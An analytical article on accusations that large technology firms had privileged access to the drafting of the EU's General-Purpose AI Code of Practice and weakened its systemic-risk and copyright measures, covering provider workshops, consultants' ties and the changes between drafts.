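# People vs Big Tech and the criticism of industry influence on the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

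## Who criticised the Code of Practice, and what was being drafted?

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) is a voluntary document that tells developers of general-purpose AI models how they can meet their duties under the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence. These models, such as those behind ChatGPT, can perform many different tasks, and other companies build them into their own products. Independent experts appointed by the European Commission wrote the Code between September 2024 and July 2025. While they were still writing, Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that researches corporate lobbying of the EU, and LobbyControl, which does similar work in Germany, accused large technology firms of using privileged access to weaken the text. Both groups belong to People vs Big Tech, a European network of civil society organisations.

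### What the law requires and what the Code adds

The AI Act puts duties on model providers, the companies that develop general-purpose models and place them on the EU market. Under *Article 53*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, every provider must do four things:

- keep technical documentation of the model's training, testing and evaluation, and hand it to the authorities on request;
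- give downstream providers, the companies that build on the model, enough information to understand its capabilities and limits;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content used for training.

Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence and make its weights public are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model carries systemic risk.

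Systemic risk is a legal term for a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced models, one that can spread at scale and seriously damage, for example, public health, security or fundamental rights. Providers of models with systemic risk have further duties under *Article 55*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu. They must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. They must also notify the Commission that they have such a model, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Both sets of duties began to apply on 2 August 2025.

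All of this is very general. Article 55 requires providers to mitigate systemic risks, but it doesn't specify which risks to test for or how much testing is enough. One reason is that detailed rules would quickly become outdated. Another is that lawmakers worked in haste. The Commission's original 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, and lawmakers added them only after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. They left the detail to codes of practice. The European Commission's *Recital 116* says these codes should, among other things, help to establish a risk taxonomy, a list of the types of systemic risk and their sources.

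Neither the European Parliament nor the Council, which represents the member states, had asked for codes of practice in its negotiating position. The idea entered during the closed negotiations of late 2023, apparently from a paper in which France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for these models and proposed self-regulation through codes of conduct. If so, anyone who had watched the lobbying of those three governments could reasonably see the codes themselves as a concession.

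A company has the same legal duties whether or not it signs the Code. Signatories can point to the Code to show compliance, while other companies must show the European Commission another adequate means of compliance. On its page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission promises signatories less administrative work and more legal certainty. Signatories can also leave at any time, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

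The protection is limited because following the Code does not create a legal presumption that a company complies, as following a harmonised standard does. Harmonised standards are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. When the Code came out, the Commission had not requested one for general-purpose models, so the Code was the only ready-made way to show compliance.

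Although the code was voluntary, Article 56 let the Commission impose common rules of its own if no adequate code was ready by 2 August 2025, which gave companies a reason to take part in the drafting. The 2024 wording, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, also let the Commission give a code general validity across the EU. A 2026 amendment removed that power.

### How the drafting worked

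The AI Office, the Commission unit that supervises model providers, organised the drafting. It set up four working groups: one on transparency and copyright, one on identifying and assessing systemic risks, one on technical measures against those risks, and one on providers' internal risk management and governance. The groups' chairs and vice-chairs, thirteen independent experts in all, wrote the drafts. They included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Nuria Oliver and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake.

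| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 30 July 2024 | AI Office invites organisations to take part |
| 30 September 2024 | Online kick-off plenary |
| 14 November 2024 | First draft |
| 19 December 2024 | Second draft |
| 11 March 2025 | Third draft |
| 2 May 2025 | Legal deadline for a finished code |
| 10 July 2025 | Final text |
| 2 August 2025 | Model providers' duties begin to apply |

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, which left only nine months to organise the process, consult and write the Code. The chairs finished ten weeks late.

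The number of participants depends on what is counted. The Commission reported nearly 1,000 attendees in *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice took place* (2024) and input from more than 1,000 stakeholders in *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). *The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025), a briefing for members of the European Parliament, cites a Commission figure of nearly 1,400 participants in the first drafting round. Participation was broad, but these counts do not show whose comments changed the text.

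Participants had unequal standing, both in law and in practice. Article 56 allows the AI Office to invite model providers and national authorities "to participate in the drawing-up" of a code, while civil society organisations, academics, downstream providers and independent experts "may support the process". According to the European Commission's call for participants, everyone admitted to the plenary could join working groups and comment on drafts. As well as the plenary, model providers were invited by the Commission to separate workshops with the chairs. These workshops later became the main subject of the complaint about access.

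### People vs Big Tech and the groups that spoke

People vs Big Tech began in the summer of 2021, when the EU was negotiating the Digital Services Act, on online platforms, and the Digital Markets Act, on the market power of the largest ones. Its founding text, *The People's Declaration*, deals with the debates over those laws and does not discuss AI models. Its signatories called on lawmakers to curb the recommendation algorithms that spread hate and disinformation, end advertising based on surveillance, and give regulators real auditing powers.

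According to People vs Big Tech, 113 organisations from 23 of the 27 member states and the United Kingdom had signed the Declaration by the end of 2021. Later counts vary. The coalition's undated home page gives 123 member organisations. The Declaration's page, which carries a 2026 copyright notice, has a counter showing 155 signatories, a list of 170 names, and a reference to a movement of "more than 120 organisations". The counts may differ because signing is not the same as membership, or because nobody has updated them together. Ekō, a global campaign group that is itself a signatory, and Luminate Strategic Initiatives, a grant-maker, support the website.

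People vs Big Tech's "first major priority" was to stop technology companies and their lobbyists from becoming the "dominant designers" of future technology regulation. A code of practice that model providers help to draft is almost a textbook example of that concern. But the network appears to have published no statement on the Code in its own name, and it mentions AI only briefly on its home page, in a passage on monopoly power.

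Two members of People vs Big Tech, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, published an investigation of the drafting, *Coded for Privileged Access*, on 30 April 2025. Kroet (2025) reported on it for the broadcaster Euronews the same day in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*. Both organisations are listed as signatories of the Declaration, as is the online campaign group Avaaz. ARTICLE 19, which defends freedom of expression, is not, so anything it argues about the Code is the position of an ally. The other signatories are not committed, by signing the Declaration in 2021, to what these two organisations wrote about a different law four years later.

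### What Corporate Europe Observatory had found before

Corporate Europe Observatory had worked on AI lobbying for more than two years before it turned to the Code. In *The lobbying ghost in the machine*, Schyns (2023) followed the AI Act through the Parliament and the Council in 2021 and 2022. She used documents released under freedom of information rules, about a dozen interviews, and a database of meetings that members of the European Parliament had declared.

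The documents consistently show that Google and Microsoft wanted the legal duties to fall on the companies that put a general-purpose system to a particular use, not on the company that built it. Microsoft told the Council presidency that it saw no need for a specific section on such systems. The US government argued similarly in a paper to the presidency. The Council then postponed the question, leaving the Commission to work out the rules at least a year and a half later.

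The meeting data are weaker evidence. Industry and trade associations accounted for 56 per cent of 1,012 declared meetings. Google had the most, with 28, but the European consumer organisation BEUC came second, with 18. Most members did not have to declare any meetings, nor did their assistants, who do much of the drafting. Schyns acknowledged that secrecy in the Council made it hard to trace how the lobbying had worked, but concluded that it "certainly appears to have had the desired effect". Schyns inferred this from the match between what companies asked for and what they got. Much of the argument about the Code would rest on the same kind of inference.

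The second report, Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023), appeared that November, when negotiators were arguing over "foundation models", which the Act later called general-purpose models. The group counted 97 meetings on AI that senior Commission officials held in 2023, 84 of them with industry and trade associations, 12 with civil society and one with academics or research institutes. It also obtained the companies' position papers. Meta had sent member states a 134-page table with its own wording for dozens of provisions. Microsoft had asked for references to independent experts to be removed from the duties on foundation models, and both Microsoft and Google had opposed a duty to disclose copyrighted training material.

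The subtitle was *How Big Tech undermined the AI Act*, but the Act was not yet finished. On these figures, companies did have privileged access in 2023, though the final text gave them only some of what they wanted. As Microsoft wanted, Article 55 does not require outside experts to evaluate a model. However, Article 53 requires every provider to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, despite objections from companies that had called copyright disclosure burdensome or unnecessary.

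The most important part of *Byte by byte* for the later dispute is Corporate Europe Observatory's warning, near the end, that the Commission and the standards bodies would still have much to decide after a political deal, giving industry another avenue for influence. Bram Vranken, a researcher at the group, repeated the warning in Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*. The partnership behind the 2025 investigation was already in place in March 2024. As the Parliament approved the Act that month, the group joined LobbyControl and the French Observatoire des multinationales in research on two European start-ups, Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha. According to corpwatchers.eu, the three groups argued that the start-ups had worked alongside the large American firms to undermine the law.

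Corporate Europe Observatory then tested its forecast on technical standards. For *Bias baked in* (2025), it tried to find out who sat on the joint committee writing the standards for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or policing. The standards bodies publish no membership list, so the researchers searched LinkedIn and other public pages and identified 143 people. Of these, 54 worked for corporations and 24 for consultancies, together 55 per cent. Another 23 came from academia and think tanks, and 13 from civil society.

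This was a partial sample, since the Commission put the number of experts at more than 200. The group saw no reason to think that some kinds of member were more likely than others to list themselves online, but this assumption is doubtful because consultants, unlike trade unionists, have a commercial motive to advertise committee work. Commission officials nevertheless conceded to the researchers that industry was the majority, and called this "a functional feature" of highly technical standards. In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the Commission also defended the transparency of the process. The group later complained to the European Ombudsman, who examines maladministration in EU bodies. The resulting inquiry, described in the Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, concerns the standards and not the Code.

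The interviews in *Bias baked in* help explain what the group expected next better than the headcount does, because they describe how companies influence a text during drafting. A company that already has an internal policy can offer it as the starting text, and everyone else then argues about amendments. One dispute concerned an international standard on AI management that a Microsoft employee had edited. According to an expert on the committee, large American companies pushed for Europe to adopt it. Others objected that it covered risks to an organisation, whereas the Act covers risks to people's health, safety and rights. The Commission agreed that the two did not match. The dispute delayed work on that part of the standards for more than a year.

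The report's last "tactic" was the Code itself. Corporate Europe Observatory called the setting as friendly to industry as standard-setting, "if not more" so, and predicted that model providers would do "the bulk of the work" in workshops closed to others. The accompanying press release, *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025), said more mildly that the Code was being drafted "with significant input from Big Tech companies". The milder claim fits the published procedure better, because although providers had their own meetings with the chairs, the chairs wrote the text and had put two drafts before all the participants by January 2025.

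## Did model providers have privileged access to the drafting?

Model providers had privileged access in the sense that they discussed the Code with the chairs in workshops closed to other participants. The European Commission never hid this. In *Coded for Privileged Access*, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl also argued that civil society's part in the drafting was largely for show ("Potemkin participation") and that consultants who helped run the process had ties to the companies the Code was meant to regulate. The complaint about participation is mostly justified. The consultants' ties are real, but nobody has shown that they affected the Code.

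### How the two groups investigated

The two groups interviewed participants and obtained confidential lobbying papers, including some that Google and Microsoft had sent to member states. They also saw a private complaint from the European Writers' Council to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology. Some interviewees spoke anonymously and others under their own names. According to the European Writers' Council's *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025), the council's general secretary, Nicole Pfister Fetz, and the novelist Nina George spoke to the researchers.

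People who attended the plenaries can describe them reliably, but they can't say much about the provider workshops, which they didn't attend. The two groups quote no chair, official or company employee on what happened in those workshops, and the Commission and the AI Office did not answer their questions before publication. The lobbying papers show what the companies asked for, but not who acted on those requests. Some witnesses also had interests of their own, since the writers' council was in dispute with the same companies over copyright. However, the Commission's own web pages confirm much of what the critics said about access.

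### Two routes into the drafting

Model providers had workshops in addition to the working groups and written comments open to everyone in the plenary. Most of the dates below come from the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a page describing the process as of March 2025.

| Stage | Meetings open to all participants | Provider workshops |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first draft | Kick-off plenary, 30 September 2024 | 23 October 2024 |
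| First draft, 14 November 2024 | Working groups, week of 18 November | Before 19 December |
| Second draft, 19 December 2024 | Working groups, week of 13 January 2025 | Week of 20 January |
| Third draft, 11 March 2025 | Working groups, week of 17 March | Week of 24 March |

Providers met the chairs three weeks before the first draft came out. According to the European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024), the chairs would lead the discussion with questions, some drawn from the companies' responses to an earlier consultation. Other organisations had also responded to that consultation, but the timetable included no meeting for them to discuss their responses.

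The order of the meetings in January and March also helped providers, because they could listen to everyone else's objections in the working groups and respond to them in private a week later. A plenary for all participants then summed up each round.

A little over thirty organisations seem to have received invitations. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl cite a reported list on which fifteen, nearly half, were American companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic. MLex's *AI model providers to begin workshop discussions on EU code of practice* had already named OpenAI, Google and Meta among those invited to the October workshop. Mistral AI from France and SiloAI from Finland were also involved. The American share proves little, since American companies develop many of the most capable models and would make up much of any sensible list. The invitations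 also don't show who came or what they said.

About 350 other organisations had only the open route, which gave them limited input. Participants sent in questions beforehand through Slido, an online polling tool, and voted for the ones they wanted answered. The AI Office normally took the ten most popular, though sources said that controversial questions sometimes got no answer. Dinah van der Geest of ARTICLE 19 said that the meetings had no chat function and that participants could react to speakers only with emojis.

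The European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) describes the November meetings differently, saying that participants could offer verbal feedback, question the chairs and answer polls. Both accounts may be accurate. The two groups mention deadlines for requesting a speaking slot, so a few people who had registered in time probably spoke while the rest typed and voted. The groups say some of those deadlines fell before participants had seen the document under discussion.

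Participants had four days, including a weekend, to read the first draft before the meetings on it began. The standard period for written comments was two weeks, but the Commission allowed nearly four weeks for the second draft, across Christmas and New Year, and nineteen days for the third. These deadlines were tight for an organisation with one person working on the subject, though providers had to meet the same dates, and the chairs still received 354 written submissions on the first draft. The Commission had expected the third draft in the week of 17 February, so it was about three weeks late, slightly less than the "nearly a month" in the complaint.

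The missing records were a more serious problem. Pfister Fetz asked for a full list of participants and did not get one, so she began writing down the names she saw on the screen and looking them up afterwards to find possible allies. In October 2024 the Commission promised to give all plenary participants high-level minutes of the provider workshops. In December it still said it would share them, but the investigators' sources said participants never received them. In early 2026 a researcher was still trying to obtain workshop minutes through a formal document request.

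Without minutes, people outside the workshops could not respond to arguments made in them. The Commission has since published such records for a later code, on labelling AI-generated content, which shows that it can. It put working group minutes and a participant list online with its *First working groups convened*.

Civil society organisations had long asked for their own workshop. The chairs announced plans to invite them, along with downstream companies, only when releasing the third draft, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). Van der Geest said the organisers told civil society at its one workshop that only minor changes were still possible.

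Companies and other groups could also reach the chairs less formally. Alexander Peukert, the law professor who co-chaired the work on copyright, published a log of his meetings (Goethe University Frankfurt, *List of meetings held by Professor Peukert*). At least nine were with companies that develop AI models, including two with OpenAI and one each with Meta, Amazon and Microsoft. Five were with rights holders, such as Getty Images, the German news agency dpa and a confederation of music publishers, and one was with the non-profit Open Future. Peukert therefore heard from more than the technology industry, but his meetings may not be typical. He was one of thirteen chairs and vice-chairs, and he worked on copyright, where the rights holders also included large businesses.

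Member states also had dedicated workshops with the chairs. This may be why Google and Microsoft sent their papers to national governments, since a ministry they persuaded could also argue their case to the chairs.

### Staff and lobbying budgets

Even if everyone had been offered the same meetings, companies with enough staff to attend all of them would have had an advantage. Civil society organisations often had one or two people to follow the entire process. A source at a non-profit working on AI governance told the investigators that the large companies had more policy staff than all civil society organisations combined, but the investigators give no headcount to support this impression.

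Lobbying spending is better documented. The technology industry was spending about €151 million a year on lobbying in Brussels in 2025, over 50 per cent more than four years earlier, according to research by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl (reported in Kroet, *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims*, 2025). The two groups' 2026 study gives a much lower figure of €73 million for large technology companies because it covers only organisations that spend more than €1 million a year (Daniel Freund, *From Big Tech to Big Pharma*, 2026). Among those organisations, technology was the biggest-spending sector, ahead of banking. Meta spent €10 million, Amazon €9 million and Apple €8 million (Pisonero Hernández, *Tech giants top lobbying spending*).

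This money also pays for meetings outside the drafting process. *Innovation or irrelevance*, an analysis by SOMO, a Dutch organisation that studies multinational companies, reports that large technology firms met senior Commission staff more than once per working day in the first half of 2025. AI was the most common subject. Neither the sums nor the meetings are specific to the Code, but they are largely enough for this part of the argument because they show that the companies could easily afford to follow every draft and working group.

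### Leaving or staying

Some participants began to doubt that taking part was worth the effort. Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, left the drafting on 2 April 2025, three weeks after the third draft. It objected to the lack of safeguards for the right to information and to the industry's "overwhelming influence in the process", according to Agence Europe's *Reporters Without Borders pulls out of European ‘AI Code of Practice’ negotiations*.

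Others shared the frustration but stayed. One civil society representative told the investigators that staying let the organisers "rubber stamp" the result, but that the minimum protections might drop further if groups like theirs left.

Model providers had much more leverage than civil society groups when they threatened to leave. The Code loses some legitimacy when a press freedom group walks out, but a voluntary code applies to almost nobody if the main providers refuse to sign. Meta's top lobbyist had said that the company would not sign without significant changes, and Google had cast doubt on its own participation. Another civil society representative said that without their signatures the Code would be "a joke", so the drafters had to concede enough to get them. This leverage came from the Code being voluntary, and the companies would have kept it even if the chairs had opened every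 workshop to the public.

### The case for separate workshops

Google made the opposite complaint at a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, saying that other stakeholders heavily outweighed model developers. By headcount this was true, since providers made up fewer than one in ten of the nearly 400 organisations that the AI Office had approved. But participants did not vote on the text. The chairs decided what to change, and a company with its own workshop had a better chance of persuading them than an organisation submitting a question on Slido.

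The Commission's public reply to the investigation was weak. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told Kroet that no one had received "structural favouring" and that all participants could engage "through the same channels". The Commission's own page on the process contradicts the second claim, as it describes dedicated workshops for providers "in addition to their Plenary participation".

A better defence on the same page is that providers are the Code's "main addressees". They have to carry out the measures, and they know which tests they can run and what a given duty would cost. The chairs would probably have written a worse code if they had never questioned providers closely. The AI Act also gives providers a larger role than civil society in drawing up codes. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told the investigators that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, because the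 Commission gave providers direct access but also included civil society, which the Act did not require.

The need for technical advice justifies holding provider workshops, but not withholding the minutes or leaving civil society's workshop until the text was nearly settled. Confidentiality is also a weak reason to withhold the minutes. The workshops ran under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they hear but not say who said it, and companies were already speaking in front of their competitors. Minutes without names would have revealed little that those competitors did not already know.

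Outside opinion was more favourable than the investigation suggests. The consumer group BEUC, which had contributed since September 2024, welcomed the openness of the process in its *Feedback to third draft of the AI Act’s Code of Practice* (2025). The think tank Chatham House called the process transparent and inclusive in *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025), and thought other governments could learn from it. It also reported complaints that the pace and the technical knowledge required had kept people out. It asked the AI Office to help produce a public review of which meetings should be open or closed and how to handle lobbying by very powerful companies, much the same questions the critics were asking.

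Improper access would be a more serious charge than unequal access, and it needs different evidence, such as a broken rule or a draft that the chairs showed only to companies. The April investigation contains no such evidence about the workshops. Its closest finding is that the Commission didn't keep its promise about the minutes. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, later made a separate accusation about the last weeks before the Code's publication.

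### The contractors and the Ombudsman

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl did allege a broken rule in the case of the consultants. The Commission had hired three organisations to support the AI Office during the drafting: the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera, and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank. The investigators found that all three had ties to model providers:

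- Wavestone announced in 2023 that Microsoft had selected it to help French companies adopt Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. It won a Microsoft partner award at the end of 2024, when it was already working on the Code.
- Intellera has belonged since April 2024 to Accenture, which describes itself as a key partner of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others.
- CEPS had Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft among its corporate members. Members pay between €15,000 and €30,000 a year and get input on its research priorities.

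An earlier report said that Wavestone had no general-purpose model providers among its clients. This could be true but misleading, because a consultancy that helps other firms adopt Microsoft's product has a stake in that product even if Microsoft is not a client.

The EU's Financial Regulation requires the Commission to reject a contractor whose conflicting interests could stop it from doing the work "in an independent, impartial and objective manner". The tender for this contract contained a similar condition, so whether the ties broke the rule depends partly on what the consultants did. According to people who dealt with them, the consultants managed relations with stakeholders, handled communications, collected questions for meetings, and reviewed or summarised written comments.

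Most of this is administrative. The summaries matter more, because chairs with hundreds of submissions to read may have relied on them. A slanted summary could have led the chairs to overlook an objection, though the investigators give no example of a slanted one.

Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management at the University of Vaasa in Finland, told them that the Commission has wide discretion in hiring consultants and that ties do not automatically amount to a conflict of interest. He thought the arrangement was legal but possibly problematic from a democratic point of view. He saw the important questions as whether the contractors had declared their ties and whether the Commission had accepted or checked them. Wavestone did not answer questions about conflicts, citing its customers' privacy, and the other two contractors did not reply. According to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct*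 (2025), the two groups said the Commission had not answered their follow-up questions either.

They complained to the European Ombudsman on 4 June 2025. Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that the complaint focused on the commercial interests of Wavestone and Intellera. Kroet also noted that the Ombudsman had warned in a 2020 case against giving policy contracts to companies with an interest in the relevant market.

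The precedent was apparently the case of BlackRock, an asset manager that the Commission had hired to study how bank supervision should take account of environmental and social factors. Emily O'Reilly, then the European Ombudsman, found that the Commission had not done enough to rule out legitimate doubts about a conflict of interest, according to Agence Europe's *Commission should have been “more vigilant” in the ‘BlackRock’ case*. Her finding helps the complainants because she did not require proof that BlackRock had skewed anything. The cases differ, though, because BlackRock was to write the study itself, whereas the chairs wrote the Code. The European Ombudsman also examined a later dispute over a competition policy contract, in which the Commission argued that it had put safeguards in place against such conflicts.

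No decision on the Code's contractors appears to have been made public. The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* reports that Teresa Anjinho, the current Ombudsman, described three open inquiries on AI, none of which concerned the contractors. One was about technical standards, another about outside experts who use AI to assess funding bids, and the third about possible gaps between the AI Act and the Code, for example on energy consumption. It is still not publicly known whether the consultants declared their ties to the Commission.

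## Did the drafts become weaker, and was lobbying the cause?

Between December 2024 and March 2025, the chairs weakened the Code on discrimination and on most copyright measures, and tightened it in a few other places. Large technology companies had asked for many of these changes, so lobbying is a likely cause. But the chairs gave legal reasons for the change on discrimination, and they rejected some of the industry's main requests.

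### Discrimination moves to the optional list

The risk taxonomy determines which risks the provider of a systemic-risk model has to assess. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the first draft had six: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over models, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation and "large-scale discrimination".

The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* of December 2024 kept discrimination on the mandatory list of risks but narrowed it to "large-scale, illegal discrimination". It gave as an example the widespread use of models in high-stakes automated decisions. A separate list contained risks that providers only had to consider, such as privacy infringements and child sexual abuse material.

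In the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs left four types of risk on the mandatory list: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. They moved discrimination to a list of other risks for "potential consideration".

Critics usually call this second list optional, which is slightly too strong. A provider still had to assess discrimination if two conditions held:

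- it was reasonably foreseeable that the model would pose the risk;
- the risk was specific to the model's high-impact capabilities, meaning those that match or exceed the most advanced models.

Providers would judge both conditions themselves, although they had to record their choice of risks in a report on the model. Dinah van der Geest of ARTICLE 19 objected to the first condition because companies would decide what was foreseeable. The second looks like the bigger loophole. Bias in language models is well known, so a provider could hardly call it unforeseeable, but could much more easily argue that it is not specific to advanced capabilities, because older and smaller models are biased too.

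The second draft required providers to define risk tiers, including an unacceptable tier, for every systemic risk they identified. The third draft required this only for the four mandatory types. A provider that chose to assess discrimination, which was no longer on the mandatory list, would still have needed some criterion for accepting the risk, but it would not have had to be a measurable limit.

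The third draft also gave less weight to elections. The second draft had listed manipulation as a mandatory risk, with "large-scale election interference" as an example. The third defined manipulation as distorting people's behaviour, especially over repeated exchanges with a model, and used examples such as large-scale fraud. It put risks to democratic processes on the optional list.

### Copyright

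The record on copyright is more mixed, as the wording shows that some measures survived almost intact while others lost much of their content. In *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Peukert and Castets-Renard (2025) described their section as keeping the core of the earlier drafts "in a simplified and clearer form", and the European Commission said much the same on its website.

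| Subject | Second draft | Third draft |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets from third parties | Carry out "a copyright due diligence" when acquiring a dataset; make reasonable efforts to get assurances about copyright status and lawful access, and to check that they are plausible | Make "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" on whether the crawlers that collected the data obeyed robots.txt |
| Outputs that copy protected works | Make "best efforts to prevent an overfitting" that leads to output identical or recognisably similar to works used in training | Make "reasonable efforts to mitigate the risk" that a model memorises works so closely that it repeatedly produces infringing output |
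| Infringing uses by customers | Prohibit them in the terms of use | Prohibit them in the terms of use, except for open-source models |

The largest change concerns datasets. A provider acquiring a dataset would no longer have had to ask whether its contents were lawfully obtained, only whether crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, had respected robots.txt files. Website owners use these files to list what crawlers should leave alone. Asking about them is little help with a collection of pirated books, which may not come from crawling. Open Future's *Is Web Scraping the Only Copyright Concern for AI?* (2025) criticised the chapter for dealing mostly with data from the web.

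The first draft included a check for providers to make before contracting for datasets, according to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *First Draft of the General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). Lawyers cited in Digital Watch's *GPAI Code of Practice creates legal uncertainty for non-signatories* say the final Code removed this check entirely.

Among the measures on infringing outputs, the prohibition on infringing uses survived, with a new exemption for open-source models. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl wrongly reported that it had become a duty to make reasonable efforts. They seem to have compared the headings of two different measures. The weakening was in the measure on overfitting, which is when a model learns its training material so closely that it can reproduce it. There, "best efforts" became "reasonable efforts", and the risk now counted only if the model infringed repeatedly.

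The third draft also required providers to disclose less to rights holders. The second draft committed providers to publish a summary of their copyright policy and to make public how they complied with opt-outs, the notices by which rights holders refuse the use of their works for training. The third draft only encouraged them to publish the summary, and asked them to take reasonable measures to let rights holders obtain the information on opt-outs. COMMUNIA (2025), a group that defends users' rights in copyright law, called this part of the Code "significantly watered-down".

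Other changes narrowed what providers had to do:

- Under the second draft, they had to take reasonable measures to keep their crawlers away from "widely known" piracy sites. Under the third, only sites that European courts or authorities had recognised as such counted. Rättighetsalliansen's *Code of practice for general-purpose AI, third draft*, from a Swedish rights holders' group, warned that this would leave companies free to crawl every other pirate site, since court proceedings take so long.
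- Rights holders could complain about breaches of the Code's copyright section, but no longer about the use of their works as such, as Slaughter and May's *Copyright and the third draft of the EU GPAI Code* points out. On the other hand, the chairs dropped an exemption that had spared small companies from handling complaints.

In a letter of 25 March 2025, CEATL, EFJ and EWC (2025), three federations of literary translators, journalists and writers, rejected the whole section as "toxic in its entirety". Some of their objections, such as the summary being only encouraged, are specific to the third draft. Others also apply to the second draft, which had already limited the piracy measure to sites operating on a commercial scale and ruled out checking datasets work by work. The letter is good evidence that authors did not get what they wanted, but only the objections specific to the third draft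 are evidence that the Code became weaker.

### What the companies asked for

Most of what is known about the lobbying comes from confidential papers that Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl obtained for their April 2025 investigation. Google and Microsoft used identical words to tell member states that "large-scale, illegal discrimination" should become an optional risk. The investigators concluded that the two competitors had coordinated their positions in detail. The companies may instead have copied a shared text, for example from a trade association, but either way their arguments were not independent.

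The two companies also objected to the copyright measures. They said checking datasets and ensuring lawful access would force them to "demonstrate proof of compliance" and "reverse the burden of proof". Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" and a significant threat to AI innovation in the EU. BusinessEurope, the European employers' federation, told the Swedish ministry responsible for AI policy that copyright was the "make or break" chapter. A source at a non-profit said the industry's resistance to outside evaluation was "nothing compared to" its resistance on copyright.

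*Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, an unsigned industry paper in the German parliament's lobby register, contains a longer list of demands. It also concerns the second draft, so its demands can be compared with what the chairs did next.

| Request | What happened in the third draft |
|---|---|
| Limit the taxonomy to risks that providers can effectively mitigate in the model itself | Largely granted: the mandatory list shrank, partly because other laws covered some harms |
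| Require only reasonable efforts in checking datasets | Granted, with a much narrower check |
| Require only reasonable efforts in respecting opt-outs | Refused: obeying robots.txt remained a firm commitment, with "best efforts" for other suitable opt-outs |
| Stop prescribing performance indicators | Granted, though the chairs said they had sharpened the reporting commitments instead |
| Avoid reports every six months | Partly granted: the chairs dropped a fixed six-month cycle for re-evaluating models |
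| Avoid mandatory risk assessment by third parties | Refused: the chairs strengthened the requirement |

The last refusal matters most because outside assessment gives people who don't work for the company a chance to find risks it has missed or played down. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, criticised the narrower range of risks and apparent cuts to whistleblower protection, but welcomed the fact that providers would find it harder to exempt themselves from outside assessment. The Brussels office of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, also called this a key positive in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025). But it pointed out that assessors only had to examine the risks the provider had selected, so the Code didn't require them to look for discrimination if the company had left it out.

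CDT also noted that providers would have to identify how they would decide not to release a model when their safeguards were insufficient. This too was an improvement on the second draft. The idea that industry simply wrote the third draft doesn't explain why the chairs added this requirement.

### The dispute over systemic risk

In notes to the third draft, the chairs explained that the list was shorter because they had "sharpened" it to focus on risks specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. They called some of the other risks serious, but thought other rules addressed them better, including the AI Act's own chapters on AI systems (the finished products, often built on someone else's model), data protection law, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act. In a separate explainer, quoted in the civil society letter, they said they also wanted to make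 compliance "as easy as possible" by following a safety framework that "many companies are already using".

In a letter to Virkkunen published on 25 March 2025, eight people who had negotiated the AI Act objected that making the assessment of risks to fundamental rights and democracy voluntary "was never the intention" of the agreement. Seven were current or former members of the European Parliament, from four political groups ranging from the centre-right to the Greens, and they included Brando Benifei, the Parliament's rapporteur for the Act. The eighth was Carme Artigas, a former Spanish minister who had represented the Council. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl incorrectly described all eight as current and former members of the Parliament.

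Sixteen organisations and individuals then sent their own letter, CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning*. The signatories included ARTICLE 19, the Ada Lovelace Institute, the European Writers' Council and Avaaz. People vs Big Tech, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl did not sign, so Avaaz's signature is People vs Big Tech's clearest link to the letter.

The legal dispute is about the Act's definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65), which opens with the words "specific to the high-impact capabilities" and mentions fundamental rights only later. The chairs read the opening words as a requirement that a risk arise from what the most advanced models can do. In their view, a risk to fundamental rights that didn't meet this requirement was not systemic.

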